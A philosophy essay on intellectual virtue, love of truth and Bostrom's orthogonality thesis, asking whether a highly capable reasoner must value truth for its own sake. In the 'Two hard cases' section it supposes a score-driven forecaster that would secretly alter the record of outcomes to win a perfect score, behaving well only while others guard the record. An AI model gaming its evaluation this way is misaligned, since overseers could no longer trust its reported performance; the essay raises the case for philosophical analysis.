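# Intellectual virtue, love of truth and capable reasoning

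## Two questions about reasoning and the love of truth

An intellectual virtue is an excellence of a thinker, much as courage and generosity are excellences of conduct. The usual examples are open-mindedness, intellectual humility, carefulness and perseverance, and some philosophers would add good eyesight and a sound memory. Virtue epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge that studies these excellences, dates from the early 1980s. Many virtue epistemologists think that an excellent thinker must love truth, meaning that she wants to get things right whether or not this brings her anything else. In a separate debate, people who write about artificial intelligence disagree over whether a mind's intelligence limits what it could want. Together the two debates raise two questions. Must a highly capable reasoner value truth for its own sake? And if it must, does that limit the practical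 goals it could have?

Suppose two equally skilled defence lawyers work on the same case. Both find the hole in the prosecution's timeline and know which witness will falter under questioning, and nobody in the courtroom could tell them apart. But one is curious and wants to know what happened on the night of the crime, while the other is strategic and wants an acquittal. The strategic lawyer is modelled on an example in *Veritic Desire* (Pritchard, 2021), which describes an advocate with prodigious cognitive skills who cares whether her story is true only as far as she needs to make it plausible. The difference between the lawyers shows when the truth is no longer useful to them. If unread documents surfaced the day after the verdict that would reveal who committed the crime but couldn't change anything, only the curious lawyer would read them.

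The strategic lawyer gives truth only instrumental value, because she wants it to help her get something else. The curious lawyer gives it final (or non-instrumental) value, because she values it for its own sake. Most people do both at once, and Pritchard says explicitly that a virtuous thinker will often want particular truths for practical reasons. He asks only that the thinker also have an underlying desire for truth for its own sake. He also distinguishes valuing a thing for its own sake from the thing deserving to be valued that way. A miser values money for its own sake although money doesn't deserve it, whereas Pritchard thinks truth does. But the two questions above concern what a reasoner in fact values, and a reasoner could fail to value truth for its own sake even if truth deserved it.

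Epistemic goods are things like truth, knowledge and understanding, and the chapter *Epistemic ethics* adds wisdom. A capable reasoner is an agent that predicts, plans and solves problems very well, whatever it wants. Both lawyers are capable reasoners, and a machine could be one too.

### Two accounts of intellectual virtue

Virtue epistemologists disagree about whether the strategic lawyer has intellectual virtues. Virtue reliabilists hold that an intellectual virtue is a stable quality that reliably gets a thinker to the truth, whatever her motives. Ernest Sosa started the movement with this view in his 1980 paper "The Raft and the Pyramid", which tried to settle a dispute between foundationalists, who think that justified beliefs rest on a layer of basic ones, and coherentists, who think that beliefs justify one another by fitting together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's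 *Virtue Epistemology*, Sosa describes a virtue as "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error". In his more careful version, a virtue is something in the thinker's nature that mostly gets her to the truth in a certain field, in a certain environment and under certain conditions. Good eyesight, for example, is a virtue for judging the colours of nearby things in daylight but is little use for judging them at midnight. Sosa's main examples are reason, perception, introspection and memory. John Greco, another reliabilist, counts both inborn faculties and acquired habits as virtues if they help a person reach truth and avoid error in some field. By Sosa's definition, the strategic lawyer can have every virtue that her colleague has, as long as her private beliefs are as accurate.

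Responsibilists hold that the virtues are acquired character traits, and that a good motive is part of having them. In *Responsibilism within Reason*, Sylvan (2020) describes the view as a reaction to Sosa, whose early theory was too close to plain reliabilism for critics who wanted a sharper break with tradition. Lorraine Code first stated responsibilism explicitly in 1987, in *Epistemic Responsibility* (second edition 2020). According to Axtell (1997), in *Recent Work on Virtue Epistemology*, her biggest departure from Sosa is that she assigns virtues to persons rather than to their faculties. A person, unlike her eyes, can be held responsible for how she conducts an inquiry. James Montmarquet (1993) took the chief virtue to be epistemic conscientiousness, a desire for truth and for the avoidance of error. Because a fanatic may also have this desire, he added virtues such as impartiality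 and sobriety to keep it in check. Linda Zagzebski, in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), required both a motive of this kind and reliable success in acting on it. The strategic lawyer falls short by the standards of all three, however good her memory.

Montmarquet had two arguments against defining intellectual virtue by its results. First, he thinks that if we learned a demon had rigged the world so that careful, open-minded inquiry led away from the truth and sloppiness led towards it, we would not start to regard Galileo as intellectually vicious. Second, he observes that Aristotle, Ptolemy, Galileo, Newton and Einstein seem more or less equally virtuous, although they were far from equally successful at reaching the truth. Reliabilists have an answer to the first argument. According to Axtell, Sosa lets us judge a believer in the demon's world by how reliable her faculties would be in ours,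 and by that test Galileo still counts as virtuous. This answer helps less with Ptolemy, who lived in our world and wrongly believed that the earth was at the centre of the universe. A reliabilist could say that Ptolemy was reliable over a narrower field than Einstein, or that admiring someone's character is different from rating his abilities.

In practice the camps overlap. Responsibilists who want to explain knowledge in terms of virtue have trouble with easy cases. When the power fails at night, a person sitting at a desk knows at once that the lights are out, without any good motive playing a part. Ahlstrom-Vij (2015), in *Against the Bifurcation of Virtue*, reports that responsibilists have recently responded by recognising two sorts of virtue, only one of which requires such a motive. Jason Baehr, for instance, holds that virtues of character involve a positive attitude towards epistemic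 goods, but accepts that reliability alone makes a trait a virtue in another legitimate sense. Ahlstrom-Vij sees no good reason for the split and thinks reliabilism is the stronger view.

Greco, by contrast, includes a motive in a reliabilist account. In Sylvan's summary, he thinks that a fully virtuous belief must come from a reliable disposition and also manifest the dispositions of someone motivated to believe the truth. This motive is less demanding than love of truth. The strategic lawyer also wants true beliefs about the prosecution's witness, because false ones lose cases.

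### The orthogonality thesis

The standard statement of the other dispute is in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Bostrom claims that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A mind far cleverer than any human could have the one fundamental goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. He was writing about artificial intelligence, and opened with a warning against picturing artificial minds as if they had human drives.

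Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is close to what "capable reasoner" means here. He keeps it narrow because some philosophers use "rationality" for something more demanding. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that. He needs only the point that such a man could still be intelligent, since he could plan well for his peculiar ends. He deals in the same way with the idea that a fully rational agent would grasp moral facts and act on them.

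The thesis has other qualifications. A very dim system may lack the memory for complicated goals. A system may also need some intelligence to have a goal at all, because a goal has to connect with the system's decisions. A clever mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long if it could alter itself. Most important, Bostrom's claim is about what is logically possible. He doesn't claim that engineers could easily give a superintelligent agent any goal they liked. Someone could therefore accept the thesis and still expect most very intelligent minds to be curious in practice.

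Bostrom's support for the thesis is conceptual, not experimental. He argues that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. He also draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, knowledge alone could not force a new goal on a mind. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume. Even if certain beliefs did motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

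Bostrom lists final values that people associate with wisdom but that we can't assume a superintelligence would share. Scientific curiosity comes first on the list, and humility comes later. He allows that designers might, with deliberate effort, build a machine that values such things. He also expects intelligent agents to want many kinds of information as a means to their other goals, so his typical superintelligence would resemble the strategic lawyer in valuing truth for its usefulness.

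### An argument from virtue to goals

Someone who thinks that excellent thinkers must love truth has the materials for an objection to Bostrom:

1. Excellent reasoning requires intellectual virtue.
2. Intellectual virtue requires love of truth, that is, the final valuing of truth or other epistemic goods.
3. So every excellent reasoner has at least one final value.
4. That value limits the practical goals the reasoner can have.
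5. So intelligence and goals are not independent.

The opening premise, that an excellent thinker has some intellectual virtues, looks safe. It follows from a characterisation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* calls uncontroversial, on which the virtues are characteristics that promote intellectual flourishing "or which make for an excellent cognizer". The claim that virtue requires love of truth, which philosophers call the motivational requirement, is much more contentious. *Must We Love Epistemic Goods?* (2021) describes it as a widely held view of the virtues of character and argues against it.

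Step 3 follows from the two premises before it, provided that "intellectual virtue" means the same in both. The inference would fail if step 1 used the term in a reliabilist sense and step 2 in a responsibilist one. Step 4 doesn't follow from anything earlier and needs its own defence. It has some initial appeal, because Pritchard describes the love of truth as an abiding aspiration to avoid inaccuracy and deceit, one that shapes what a person asserts as well as what she believes. Such a person seems badly suited to fraud. But Pritchard also means self-deceit, and someone can want to avoid being deceived while still being willing to deceive others.

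"Excellent" is also ambiguous. It can mean effective, so that an excellent reasoner gets the right answers and makes plans that work, or admirable, so that we think well of her as a thinker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same contrast between the two families of virtue. The faculties that interest reliabilists, such as eyesight, are an effective means to truth, while traits such as fair-mindedness and intellectual courage are a means to truth that also makes their owner a better person, in an intellectual sense.

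If "excellent" means admirable, the claim that an excellent reasoner must love truth is appealing, since the strategic lawyer is impressive but lacks something. But the conclusion in step 5 is about intelligence, which Bostrom understands as effectiveness. To reach that conclusion, a defender of the argument must show that nobody can be a highly effective reasoner without also being an admirable one.

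On the effective reading, the argument needs no such bridge, and its second premise becomes the claim that only thinkers who love truth become very good at finding it. This isn't absurd. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, good memory, excellent eyesight and skill at valid inference rarely explain an important scientific discovery by themselves. Creativity, thoroughness, persistence and courage usually explain more. Perhaps those traits survive years of failed experiments only in people who care about the answer for its own sake. But evidence from human scientists would not settle the matter, because Bostrom's claim covers all possible minds, and a machine might persist for other reasons.

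Step 3 is also a much weaker conclusion than step 5. Step 3 requires only that every excellent reasoner have one particular final value, of any weight, alongside any others. A paperclip maker would satisfy it with a faint but permanent curiosity that led it to pick the site with more interesting geology when two factory sites were equally productive, and it would still turn everything into paperclips. Step 5 is a claim about intelligence and goals in general. In the strictest sense, the two are independent only if every combination is possible, so step 3 would already refute independence, because no excellent reasoner could want only paperclips. But Bostrom wrote "more or less any" goal, which allows exceptions. To challenge his claim, step 4 would have to exclude a large share of the goals a mind might have, or at least the ones that people fear. How much it excludes depends on what the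 love of truth does when it competes with another goal, and on whether it includes a reluctance to deceive as well as a wish to know things.

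## What it means to love truth, to be open-minded and to be intellectually humble

Philosophers who think intellectual virtue requires a motive agree that a virtuous thinker wants truth, or something close to it. They disagree about whether she must also find it, whether she may want it for the sake of money or fame, and which truths she should care about. The answers affect what a capable reasoner must value and what else it could want, because a mind that merely respects truth has far fewer commitments than one that wants to know every truth.

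### The motive behind the virtues

Pritchard treats Linda Zagzebski's account as the canonical one. In *Virtues of the Mind*, Zagzebski (1996) counts the intellectual virtues among the moral virtues. She defines a virtue of either sort as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" (quoted in Brogaard, *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*), which combines a characteristic motivation to bring about some end with reliable success in doing so. For example, a man who means to be kind but is so inept that he keeps hurting people's feelings does not have the virtue of kindness. Zagzebski (2000) gives this example in *Responses*, her replies to critics of the book. She explains there that she keeps both components because we think of morality as a matter of the heart and also think its point is to make the world better.

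The motive has two layers. Each virtue has its own immediate aim, so a thorough person wants to be thorough and a fair-minded one wants to be fair. Each also rests on a deeper motivation to get the truth or, in the book's wider phrase, to come into cognitive contact with reality, which includes knowledge and understanding. A historian working through a parish register may be thinking only that she mustn't skip a page, but she cares about the pages because she wants to know who lived in the village.

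This layering helps Zagzebski answer William Alston, who doubted that people control their beliefs well enough to have motives for them. She replies that the motive isn't directed at any particular belief. The historian is trying to find out how many children the miller had, not trying to believe that he had four, and the belief follows from her inquiry.

The near aims can conflict, however. They include both boldness and caution, and both thinking for oneself and trusting other people. Hilary Kornblith objected that almost any belief will therefore meet the standard of one virtue and fail that of another. Zagzebski replies that the right mixture depends on the person, the subject and the stage of the inquiry. A beginner should be cautious where an expert can be bold, and it may be right to rely on others 95% of the time, although a community in which nobody thinks independently will stagnate.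 She leaves the balancing to practical wisdom and admits that this makes the theory vague. The deeper motive gives the thinker a reason to balance these aims well but no method for doing so.

Zagzebski's definition of knowledge requires a desire for truth, but it doesn't require valuing truth for its own sake. She made this point in reply to Amelie Rorty, who had objected that the best attorney may act from greed or ambition, and she added that the knower's other motives need not be pure. She compared such people with Aristotle's Laconians, who pursued virtue for the sake of goods like honour, and whom Aristotle thought good but not noble. So a greedy lawyer who wants the truth may have knowledge, and her motive may even qualify as virtuous. Zagzebski cautions, though, that beliefs formed out of ambition or nosiness aren't generally reliable.

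The strategic lawyer fares better on this view than on Pritchard's, though it doesn't excuse her entirely. She wants the truth about the prosecution's witness, and by Zagzebski's test she can know it. But she only wants a story about the night of the crime that the jury will believe, so she has no motive for truth on that subject.

Zagzebski denies that "machine-like reliability in getting to the truth" is enough for knowledge. But in the same reply she says she is offering a theory of human knowledge, not an analysis of the concept, and that other intelligent species may have different virtues. Her theory therefore gives less support than her place in the debate suggests to the claim that every capable reasoner must value truth as an end.

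Montmarquet's conscientiousness does not require success in reaching the truth, which is how he can rank Ptolemy with Einstein in intellectual virtue. Heather Battaly applies the idea to open-mindedness. Carter and Gordon report in *Openmindedness and Truth* that she would still credit Aristotle with the virtue even if the vast majority of the beliefs it gave him were false, although she allows that some other virtues may have to be reliable.

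Jason Baehr also thinks intellectual virtue doesn't require success in reaching the truth. His book *The Inquiring Mind* (2011) defines an intellectual virtue as a character trait that adds to its owner's "personal intellectual worth" because it involves "a positive psychological orientation toward epistemic goods". According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Baehr calls this orientation "love", in inverted commas. It usually takes the form of desire, but it can also be an attitude of the will such as respect. Whether a trait reliably leads to truth depends partly on luck, and he thinks luck can't make someone a better person. The virtuous thinker needs only a reasonable belief that what she does is a reliable way to reach her goals. Her love of knowledge is good partly because of what it is directed at, and would still be good if bad luck kept her from learning much.

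In *Educating for Intellectual Virtues*, Baehr distinguishes intellectual virtues from related traits by their motive. Grit is neutral, because a person can show it in pursuit of a wicked end. A good citizen learns to weigh arguments and check claims, but as a citizen she does so for the sake of a well-run community, so her interest in knowledge is instrumental. A formidable scientist may crave knowledge, and be open, rigorous and careful because of it, yet be cold to his family and colleagues. Baehr grants that this picture is simplified, adequate for teachers but not for philosophers.

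If intellectual virtue is defined as a measure of a thinker's worth, whether or not she reaches the truth, then having it doesn't show that she reasons well. Baehr argues, however, that in some fields, such as history, philosophy and morality, people can reach the truth reliably only through virtuous personal effort. If he is right, capable reasoners in those fields need to make that effort. It is a further question whether the effort has to come from love of truth, since ambition can also keep a historian working in the archive.

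### Which truths a lover of truth wants

Pritchard calls the motive veritic desire. It works mostly without reflection, so the virtuous person needn't have it in mind. People aren't born with it but come to value truth through habit and by copying admirable thinkers, and then they have to refine what they have acquired. The lawyer in his example has the skills without the desire. A person with an unrefined desire for truth is a harder case, because she values truth for its own sake and still seems to be getting something wrong.

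Suppose a thinker can learn either a weighty truth about the fundamental nature of the universe or the number of blades of grass on the lawn. Pritchard thinks that the virtuous person will choose the weighty truth because she cares about truth. So she can't simply want as many true beliefs as possible. Someone who wanted that would do better to memorise café menus than to do serious science, which is slow and may yield few truths or none.

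The number of true beliefs a person has is hard to count and doesn't show how much they have learned. Pritchard, writing outside a coffee shop, wonders whether he has one belief about its sign or several, about its colour, its shape and how far away it is. Carter and Gordon describe a character, Sansa, who starts with a single true belief, such as that snow is white, and keeps attaching alternatives to it: snow is white or the moon is made of cheese, then snow is white or the moon is made of cheese or pigs can fly. She can go on like this for ever, acquiring a new true belief each time and learning nothing. They also quote Ernest Sosa on a man at the beach who scoops up a handful of sand and counts the grains. Sosa finds it hard to see any value in having that truth unless someone was already interested in it. Bostrom's imaginary mind, whose final goal is to count the sand on Boracay, has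 that interest and wants the truth for its own sake, but few people would consider it a model of intellectual virtue.

Pritchard rejects the obvious repair, which is to say that the virtuous person loves important truths. His objection is a dilemma about what "important" means. If it means something practical, such as usefulness, the account gives the wrong answer about the doors. The truth about the universe may be useless and the truth about the lawn useful to someone buying seed, yet we still expect the virtuous person to choose the universe. The account also adds something to the motive that doesn't belong there. An artist has to think about deadlines and the cost of materials, but those concerns aren't part of what drives her to make art. If importance is instead a purely intellectual value, separate from truth, then it is mysterious, and it can't explain why someone prefers the weighty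 truth out of love for truth.

Pritchard himself proposes that the virtuous person wants to understand the fundamental nature of reality. Understanding involves grasping how truths fit together, not just knowing individual facts. A person can know a claim of theoretical physics on an expert's word without knowing how it connects with anything else. Pritchard compares the virtuous thinker to a cartographer. A rough map that gets the main structure right can be very helpful, but a map that shows every peripheral detail and omits that structure is useless. The hero of the film *The Truman Show* has plenty of true beliefs about what he is doing today or who the president is, but he doesn't realise that his whole town is a television set. His predicament is dreadful despite those true beliefs, because he is wrong about the basic structure of his world.

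This is a good answer to the café tourist. It's less clear that it gives Pritchard what he wants, a preference for deep truths that comes from the desire for truth alone. He says that accurate maps are accurate in fundamental respects, so anyone who wants accuracy already wants fundamental truths. But a street plan can leave out the geology and still be accurate. Which features are key depends on what the map is for, and Pritchard himself has the cartographer looking for the aspects that let her "usefully map" the terrain. If usefulness determines which truths are fundamental, he has brought back the practical kind of importance he had just rejected.

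Pritchard might do better to drop the map and keep the point about understanding. Some truths bear on many others. Someone who understands why the planets move as they do can work out where Mars will be next spring, whereas the number of blades of grass on a lawn settles almost nothing else. A lover of truth could prefer the deep truth because more truths come with it. She would still seem to be maximising something, but it would be the reach of her understanding rather than the number of truths she knows. This view also fits awkwardly with the curious lawyer, who seems clearly to care about truth when she wants to know who committed the crime, even though the answer tells her almost nothing about the fundamental nature of reality. Pritchard does count social life and self-understanding as part of reality, and he mentions film criticism and the classification of birds as relevant to grasping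 it. But with a scope that wide, the word "fundamental" no longer excludes much. The account probably describes the curiosity we admire better than it derives that curiosity from the desire for truth alone, since two people could both love truth and want to know quite different things.

Pritchard also denies that truth and the avoidance of error are separate goals, as they seem to be in Montmarquet's account of conscientiousness. Anyone could avoid error completely by believing nothing, and he thinks that a cartographer who wants an accurate map thereby wants to leave out mistakes. But wanting accuracy doesn't tell a cartographer who has heard one sailor's report of an island whether to draw it and risk a falsehood or leave it off and risk a gap.

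Veritic desire has no built-in stopping point, since a thinker can always enrich her picture of reality. Only limited time and other values, including ethical ones, keep Pritchard's virtuous person from spending every waking hour pursuing truth. In a mind with no other values, only limited resources would restrain the desire.

### Open-mindedness

Carter and Gordon quote Baehr's definition of an open-minded person as someone who is willing and, within limits, able to go beyond her default way of looking at something in order to take seriously the merits of a different one. The default is usually her own opinion. But Baehr thinks open-mindedness need not involve judging fairly between rival beliefs. A scientist with data that no theory yet explains must also leave her habitual ways of thinking, though she has no opponent to hear out. *Being Openminded about Openmindedness*, by contrast, compares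 the trait to the impartiality of an ideal judge, who comes to a new case without prejudging it and follows the claims where they lead.

"Able" refers to a skill, which the strategic lawyer has in plenty. Before a trial she works through the prosecution's case as if she believed it, because she needs to know how strong it will look to a jury. She is also willing, but not for the same reason as her curious colleague. Kwong (2015) classifies open-mindedness by a person's reason for practising it. It is an epistemic virtue if she does it to get to the truth, and another kind of virtue if she does it out of moral concern. An aunt who listens to her nephew's theories out of kindness may be as receptive as any scholar, but on this account her open-mindedness is not an epistemic virtue.

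Receptiveness can also be a fault. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood describe a student on her first philosophy course who becomes a Platonist, a sceptic, a Kantian and a utilitarian within sixteen weeks, giving up each theory as soon as she meets the next. They call this intellectual flaccidity. Baehr holds that taking another view seriously is virtuous only if it is reasonable for the person to believe that doing so may help her reach the truth. This depends on how strong her grounds are for her present belief, for thinking herself reliable on the subject, and for trusting the source of the challenge. By this standard, it is reasonable for a geographer to throw away a flat-earth pamphlet but not for a juror to stop listening on the first morning of a trial.

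Carter and Gordon object that the condition starts a regress. They argue that someone who is dogmatic about her grounds for a claim, or about her own reliability, is not open-minded about the claim. So she must be open-minded about those too. For that to be virtuous, it must be reasonable to think that it will help, which depends on further grounds, and so on without end. The regress seems less vicious than they suggest. Open-mindedness is a disposition, and the geographer can be ready to reconsider her reliability if something calls it into question without first investigating it or any further grounds.

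Their main puzzle is harder to resolve. Open-mindedness comes first on most lists of the intellectual virtues, so it ought to help people find the truth, but whether it does depends on what they already believe and where they live. If someone's beliefs about physics are mostly true, dogmatism protects those beliefs, while open-mindedness exposes her to arguments that might talk her out of them. She does better to be open-minded if her beliefs are mostly false. Where she lives matters too, because among honest and well-informed neighbours, a person who believes whatever he hears will do just as well as an open-minded one.

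Carter and Gordon think that intellectual courage and honesty, unlike open-mindedness, help without needing such qualifications. This contrast is doubtful, because courage in defending a false theory keeps a person wrong for longer, and they concede in a footnote that courage may raise the same puzzle. Reliabilists also never claimed that virtues succeed in all conditions. Sosa counts good eyesight as a virtue although it is little use in the dark. Open-mindedness also has a practical defence. A person can't choose to be dogmatic about her true beliefs and open-minded about her false ones, because they all look true to her. If some of her beliefs are false and the evidence she receives is better than noise, being open-minded will usually make her beliefs more accurate. But this argument supports open-mindedness only for fallible people in tolerable conditions, which is less than most of its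 admirers claim.

Battaly holds that open-mindedness is a virtue because it aims at truth, even when it misses. Carter and Gordon test this view with an imagined man called Victor. He wants to believe as many truths as possible, so he picks one large set of questions, everything that happened in Kuntsevo, Russia, between 1934 and 1954, and pursues each with a perfectly open mind. He never considers any other subject. On Battaly's view, Victor's open-mindedness would be faultless, even though he was dogmatic in choosing what to inquire into and cut himself off from understanding anything else.

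They conclude that philosophers must either stop calling open-mindedness a virtue or give up the idea that truth is the only fundamental epistemic good. They prefer giving up that idea, and suggest understanding or wisdom as further goods. Pritchard would presumably answer that Victor has the crude desire for truth and not the refined one. Either way, an open-minded person needs some sense of which questions are worth asking, and being receptive to answers doesn't provide it.

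An open-minded person need not be open-minded on every occasion, however. Mark Alfano groups open-mindedness with thoroughness, as a trait that a person has only if she shows it almost every time, and psychological experiments lead him to doubt that many people could meet that standard. Carter and Gordon reply that how often someone must succeed to count as reliable depends on the activity. Their example is Ted Williams, arguably the best hitter in baseball history, whose lifetime average was .344, so he failed about two times in three.

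### Intellectual humility

*Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) begins with Robert Nozick's puzzlement that philosophers write as if they had produced the final word on their subject. Baehr (2022), one of the paper's four authors, restates its definition of intellectual humility as a disposition to be appropriately attentive to one's intellectual limitations and to "own" them. A doctor who knows that she is weak on rare skin diseases, and sends the patient to a specialist, does both. A doctor who knows his weakness just as well but blusters is attending to the limitation without owning it.

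This definition separates skill from attitude more clearly than the definition of open-mindedness does. Noticing one's limitations is a skill that requires seeing oneself accurately, and a vain person can be good at it. Owning them is an attitude, a matter of how one responds to them. Baehr argues that this response is thoroughly social, which fits the example, since the doctor owns her weakness largely through what she says to the patient.

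Roberts and Wood see humility mainly as an unusual freedom from vanity, arrogance, the wish to dominate and the other vices of people preoccupied with their own standing. A humble thinker can ask an elementary question in a seminar because she doesn't mind looking ignorant, and she can drop a theory without feeling that she has lost a contest. Roberts and Wood think humility promotes epistemic goods only together with other intellectual virtues and doesn't itself aim at them, so a person could have it without any love of truth.

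The two accounts can classify the same person differently. An ambitious scholar might study his weaknesses closely, and admit them before his rivals can point them out, purely to protect his reputation. He is arguably humble as Whitcomb and colleagues define it, unless "owning" one's weaknesses excludes that motive, but not by Roberts and Wood's standard. A man who cares nothing for status and has no idea how little he knows would be humble by Roberts and Wood's standard but not by Whitcomb and colleagues' definition.

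Psychologists have their own reason for leaving motives out of the definition. A review of their research from the John Templeton Foundation (2020) warns against including the motives, emotions and behaviours that often accompany intellectual humility in the concept itself. A questionnaire would then have to measure all of them, and if some don't always accompany humility, it would be measuring something other than humility. A group that included all four of the philosophers as well as psychologists developed the review's definition. The narrow concept is also better for studying whether humble people love truth, because including love of truth in the definition would make the answer yes before anyone had collected any data.

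### Two hard cases

Both traits combine a skill with a motive, and an extreme case can pull the two apart. Imagine a forecaster, human or mechanical, that is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it rains on exactly 70% of the days for which it announces a 70% chance of rain, and so on for every other figure. It cares about nothing except its score. Suppose that the score is the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts of this kind. If the forecaster announces probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² when the event happens and *p*² when it doesn't, and lower is better. If the forecaster really thinks the probability is *q*, the penalty it should expect is:

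*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for announcing a probability *p* that differs from the forecaster's belief *q*. It disappears when the two are equal, so the forecaster has a selfish reason to be candid. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the penalty for being unsure, and it shrinks only if the forecaster learns more. Calibration alone isn't much of an achievement. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their average penalty is 0.21 and they know nothing specific about tomorrow. To score better, a forecaster has to look for evidence.

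To raise its score, this forecaster will consider any standpoint that might improve its predictions, and it will drop a favourite theory without regret when the theory stops working. It fits Baehr's general description of an open-minded person better than most people do. It also attends precisely to its limits, since it admits how much it doesn't know whenever it announces a probability of 60%. Whether it owns those limits is less clear, because it admits them only where the scoring rewards it. Roberts and Wood would find no vanity in it, unless it wants the score in order to outrank other forecasters. But a pocket calculator also lacks vanity, and lacking a vice seems to be a virtue only in something that could have had the vice.

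The forecaster plainly lacks the motive. Baehr and Pritchard would both deny it intellectual virtue for that reason, and Montmarquet would have to agree if it has no desire for truth beyond its score. Zagzebski might place it with the Laconians, though she would ask whether something so machine-like knows anything. The missing motive would affect what the forecaster did if it had more control. If it could choose its own questions, it would keep predicting sunrises, which is like memorising café menus. If it could secretly alter the record of what happened, it could get a perfect score more easily than by learning. Its answers would show no sign of this while somebody else set the questions and guarded the record.

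A mind that knew everything, including the fact that it did, could never reasonably believe that taking a rival view seriously might help it reach the truth. By Baehr's condition, it would never have occasion for virtuous open-mindedness. Carter and Gordon's point about physics would apply to it without exception, because dogmatism does no harm to a mind whose beliefs are all true. It would also have no intellectual limitations to own, and so no occasion for the kind of humility that Whitcomb and colleagues describe. It could still be humble in Roberts and Wood's sense, by not caring whether anyone admires it.

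Open-mindedness, and humility in the sense of owning one's limitations, are excellences for thinkers who might be wrong. That includes every actual reasoner, however capable, so none is excused from either trait. But neither can be part of what perfect reasoning is, since a mind with nothing left to learn would have no use for them. Love of truth is different, because even an all-knowing mind could have it. Such a mind can't want to find anything out, but Baehr's "love" can take the form of respect, which doesn't require having something left to learn. The mind might value having true beliefs and not merely happen to have them. It would then refuse to replace one with a comforting falsehood, even if doing so harmed none of its other aims.

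## Whether intellectual virtue requires loving truth for its own sake

Responsibilists usually treat love of truth as the basis of every other intellectual virtue. Charlie Crerar challenges this view in *Must We Love Epistemic Goods?*. He disputes its defenders' claims that we need love of truth to explain a virtue's scope, the quality of the performance, and the virtue's value.

### Scope and performance

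A virtue has to show up in more than a few situations. In *Bad Judgement*, his doctoral thesis on intellectual vice, Crerar (2018) mentions someone who takes opposing arguments seriously only when Labour politicians make them, or only on Thursdays, or only in a good mood. Nobody would call this person virtuously open-minded, and a missing love of truth would explain why. Someone who wants truth for its own sake has a reason to listen whatever the speaker, day or mood, whereas someone who wants it for another purpose has a reason to listen only while that purpose is at stake. The strategic lawyer, for example, loses interest in the crime after the verdict.

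The thesis explains the example without reference to motives. Crerar says that being open-minded partly means taking a range of views seriously, and doing so reliably, over a fairly long period and whenever it is appropriate. The Thursday listener doesn't do this, whatever his reasons. Crerar also holds that a trait can be a virtue even if it covers only part of a person's life, and a narrow virtue doesn't need a motive that applies to all of it.

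Love of truth doesn't guarantee breadth. A birdwatcher can want to know everything about wading birds for its own sake and never read a newspaper critically. A practical aim can require great breadth, as when the director of a famine-relief agency has to be right about harvests, roads, prices and politics every day. A defender of the requirement could answer that even her interest has limits, since some truths have no bearing on famine. That's correct, but it shows only that love of truth is needed for a virtue without limits, and hardly anybody has such a virtue.

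The argument from performance is that people think better when they care about the truth itself. Crerar describes someone who behaves open-mindedly only to appear enlightened to his colleagues. Such a person would presumably act receptive to criticism but skip the slow work of considering whether it is right, because his colleagues can't see that work. Zagzebski gave a more general version of the argument in 2012, in a passage Ahlstrom-Vij discusses. She described conscientiousness as the natural desire for truth made conscious, together with an effort to satisfy it with all of one's powers. She wrote that we trust trying to be connected with succeeding, and that a reflective person thinks the connection is closer when she tries with her full reflective powers.

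Ahlstrom-Vij replies that our powers of self-scrutiny are fallible and prone to self-serving bias, so trying harder to monitor ourselves sometimes makes us more reliable and sometimes doesn't. He concludes that motivation is epistemically valuable if and only if it increases your reliability. On this account, love of truth is epistemically valuable only as a means to reliability, which a reliabilist can accept without changing her theory.

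Someone can care a great deal about truth without caring about it for its own sake. A man who wants to look enlightened performs badly because looking open-minded is much easier than being open-minded. A bomb-disposal officer who wants to survive has to be right about the wiring, so she has every reason to be thorough even when nobody is watching. Performance seems to depend on how closely a reasoner's goal is tied to being right.

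Love of truth has an advantage over practical goals because it gives a person a reason to seek the truth even when a practical goal doesn't. A lawyer who pleads better when she believes in her client has a practical reason to stop asking whether he did it, and if she doesn't love truth, she may have no reason to keep asking. But a skilled enough lawyer could plead just as well while privately keeping track of the evidence, so the advantage is greatest for people who are bad at pretending.

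### Value

The argument from value is the strongest of the three. In *Bad Judgement* Crerar describes a way of admiring people for who they are and not merely for what they can do. We would still respect an inquisitive, brave and diligent person who, through bad luck, had poor faculties and no real cognitive skill. We would think much less of someone with keen faculties who was lazy, sloppy and conformist, and might even resent him for wasting his gifts. The first person has a kind of value that doesn't come from her results, and love of truth is a natural explanation of it.

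The way people praise each other supports this. Crerar (2017) points out in *Motivational approaches to intellectual vice* that we don't praise someone for giving to charity if he gave only for selfish reasons or by mistake. To earn praise, a person has to do the good thing on purpose and for the right reasons. Crerar therefore accepted in that paper that intellectual virtue requires a particular orientation towards epistemic goods. A year later, in his thesis, he still thought that virtue requires good intellectual motives, but he departed from the standard view on whether a virtuous person must care about truth for its own sake. By 2021 he disputed the claim that every virtue of intellectual character rests on a love of epistemic goods.

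The right reason for careful thinking needn't be love of truth. Suppose one nurse checks every dose twice because she can't bear the thought of harming a patient, and another does it because the hospital audits the charts. Most people would admire the first nurse's carefulness and think it reflects her character. Yet she doesn't value knowing the correct dose for its own sake. We seem to want a thinker's care to come from a good motive, and love of truth is only one such motive.

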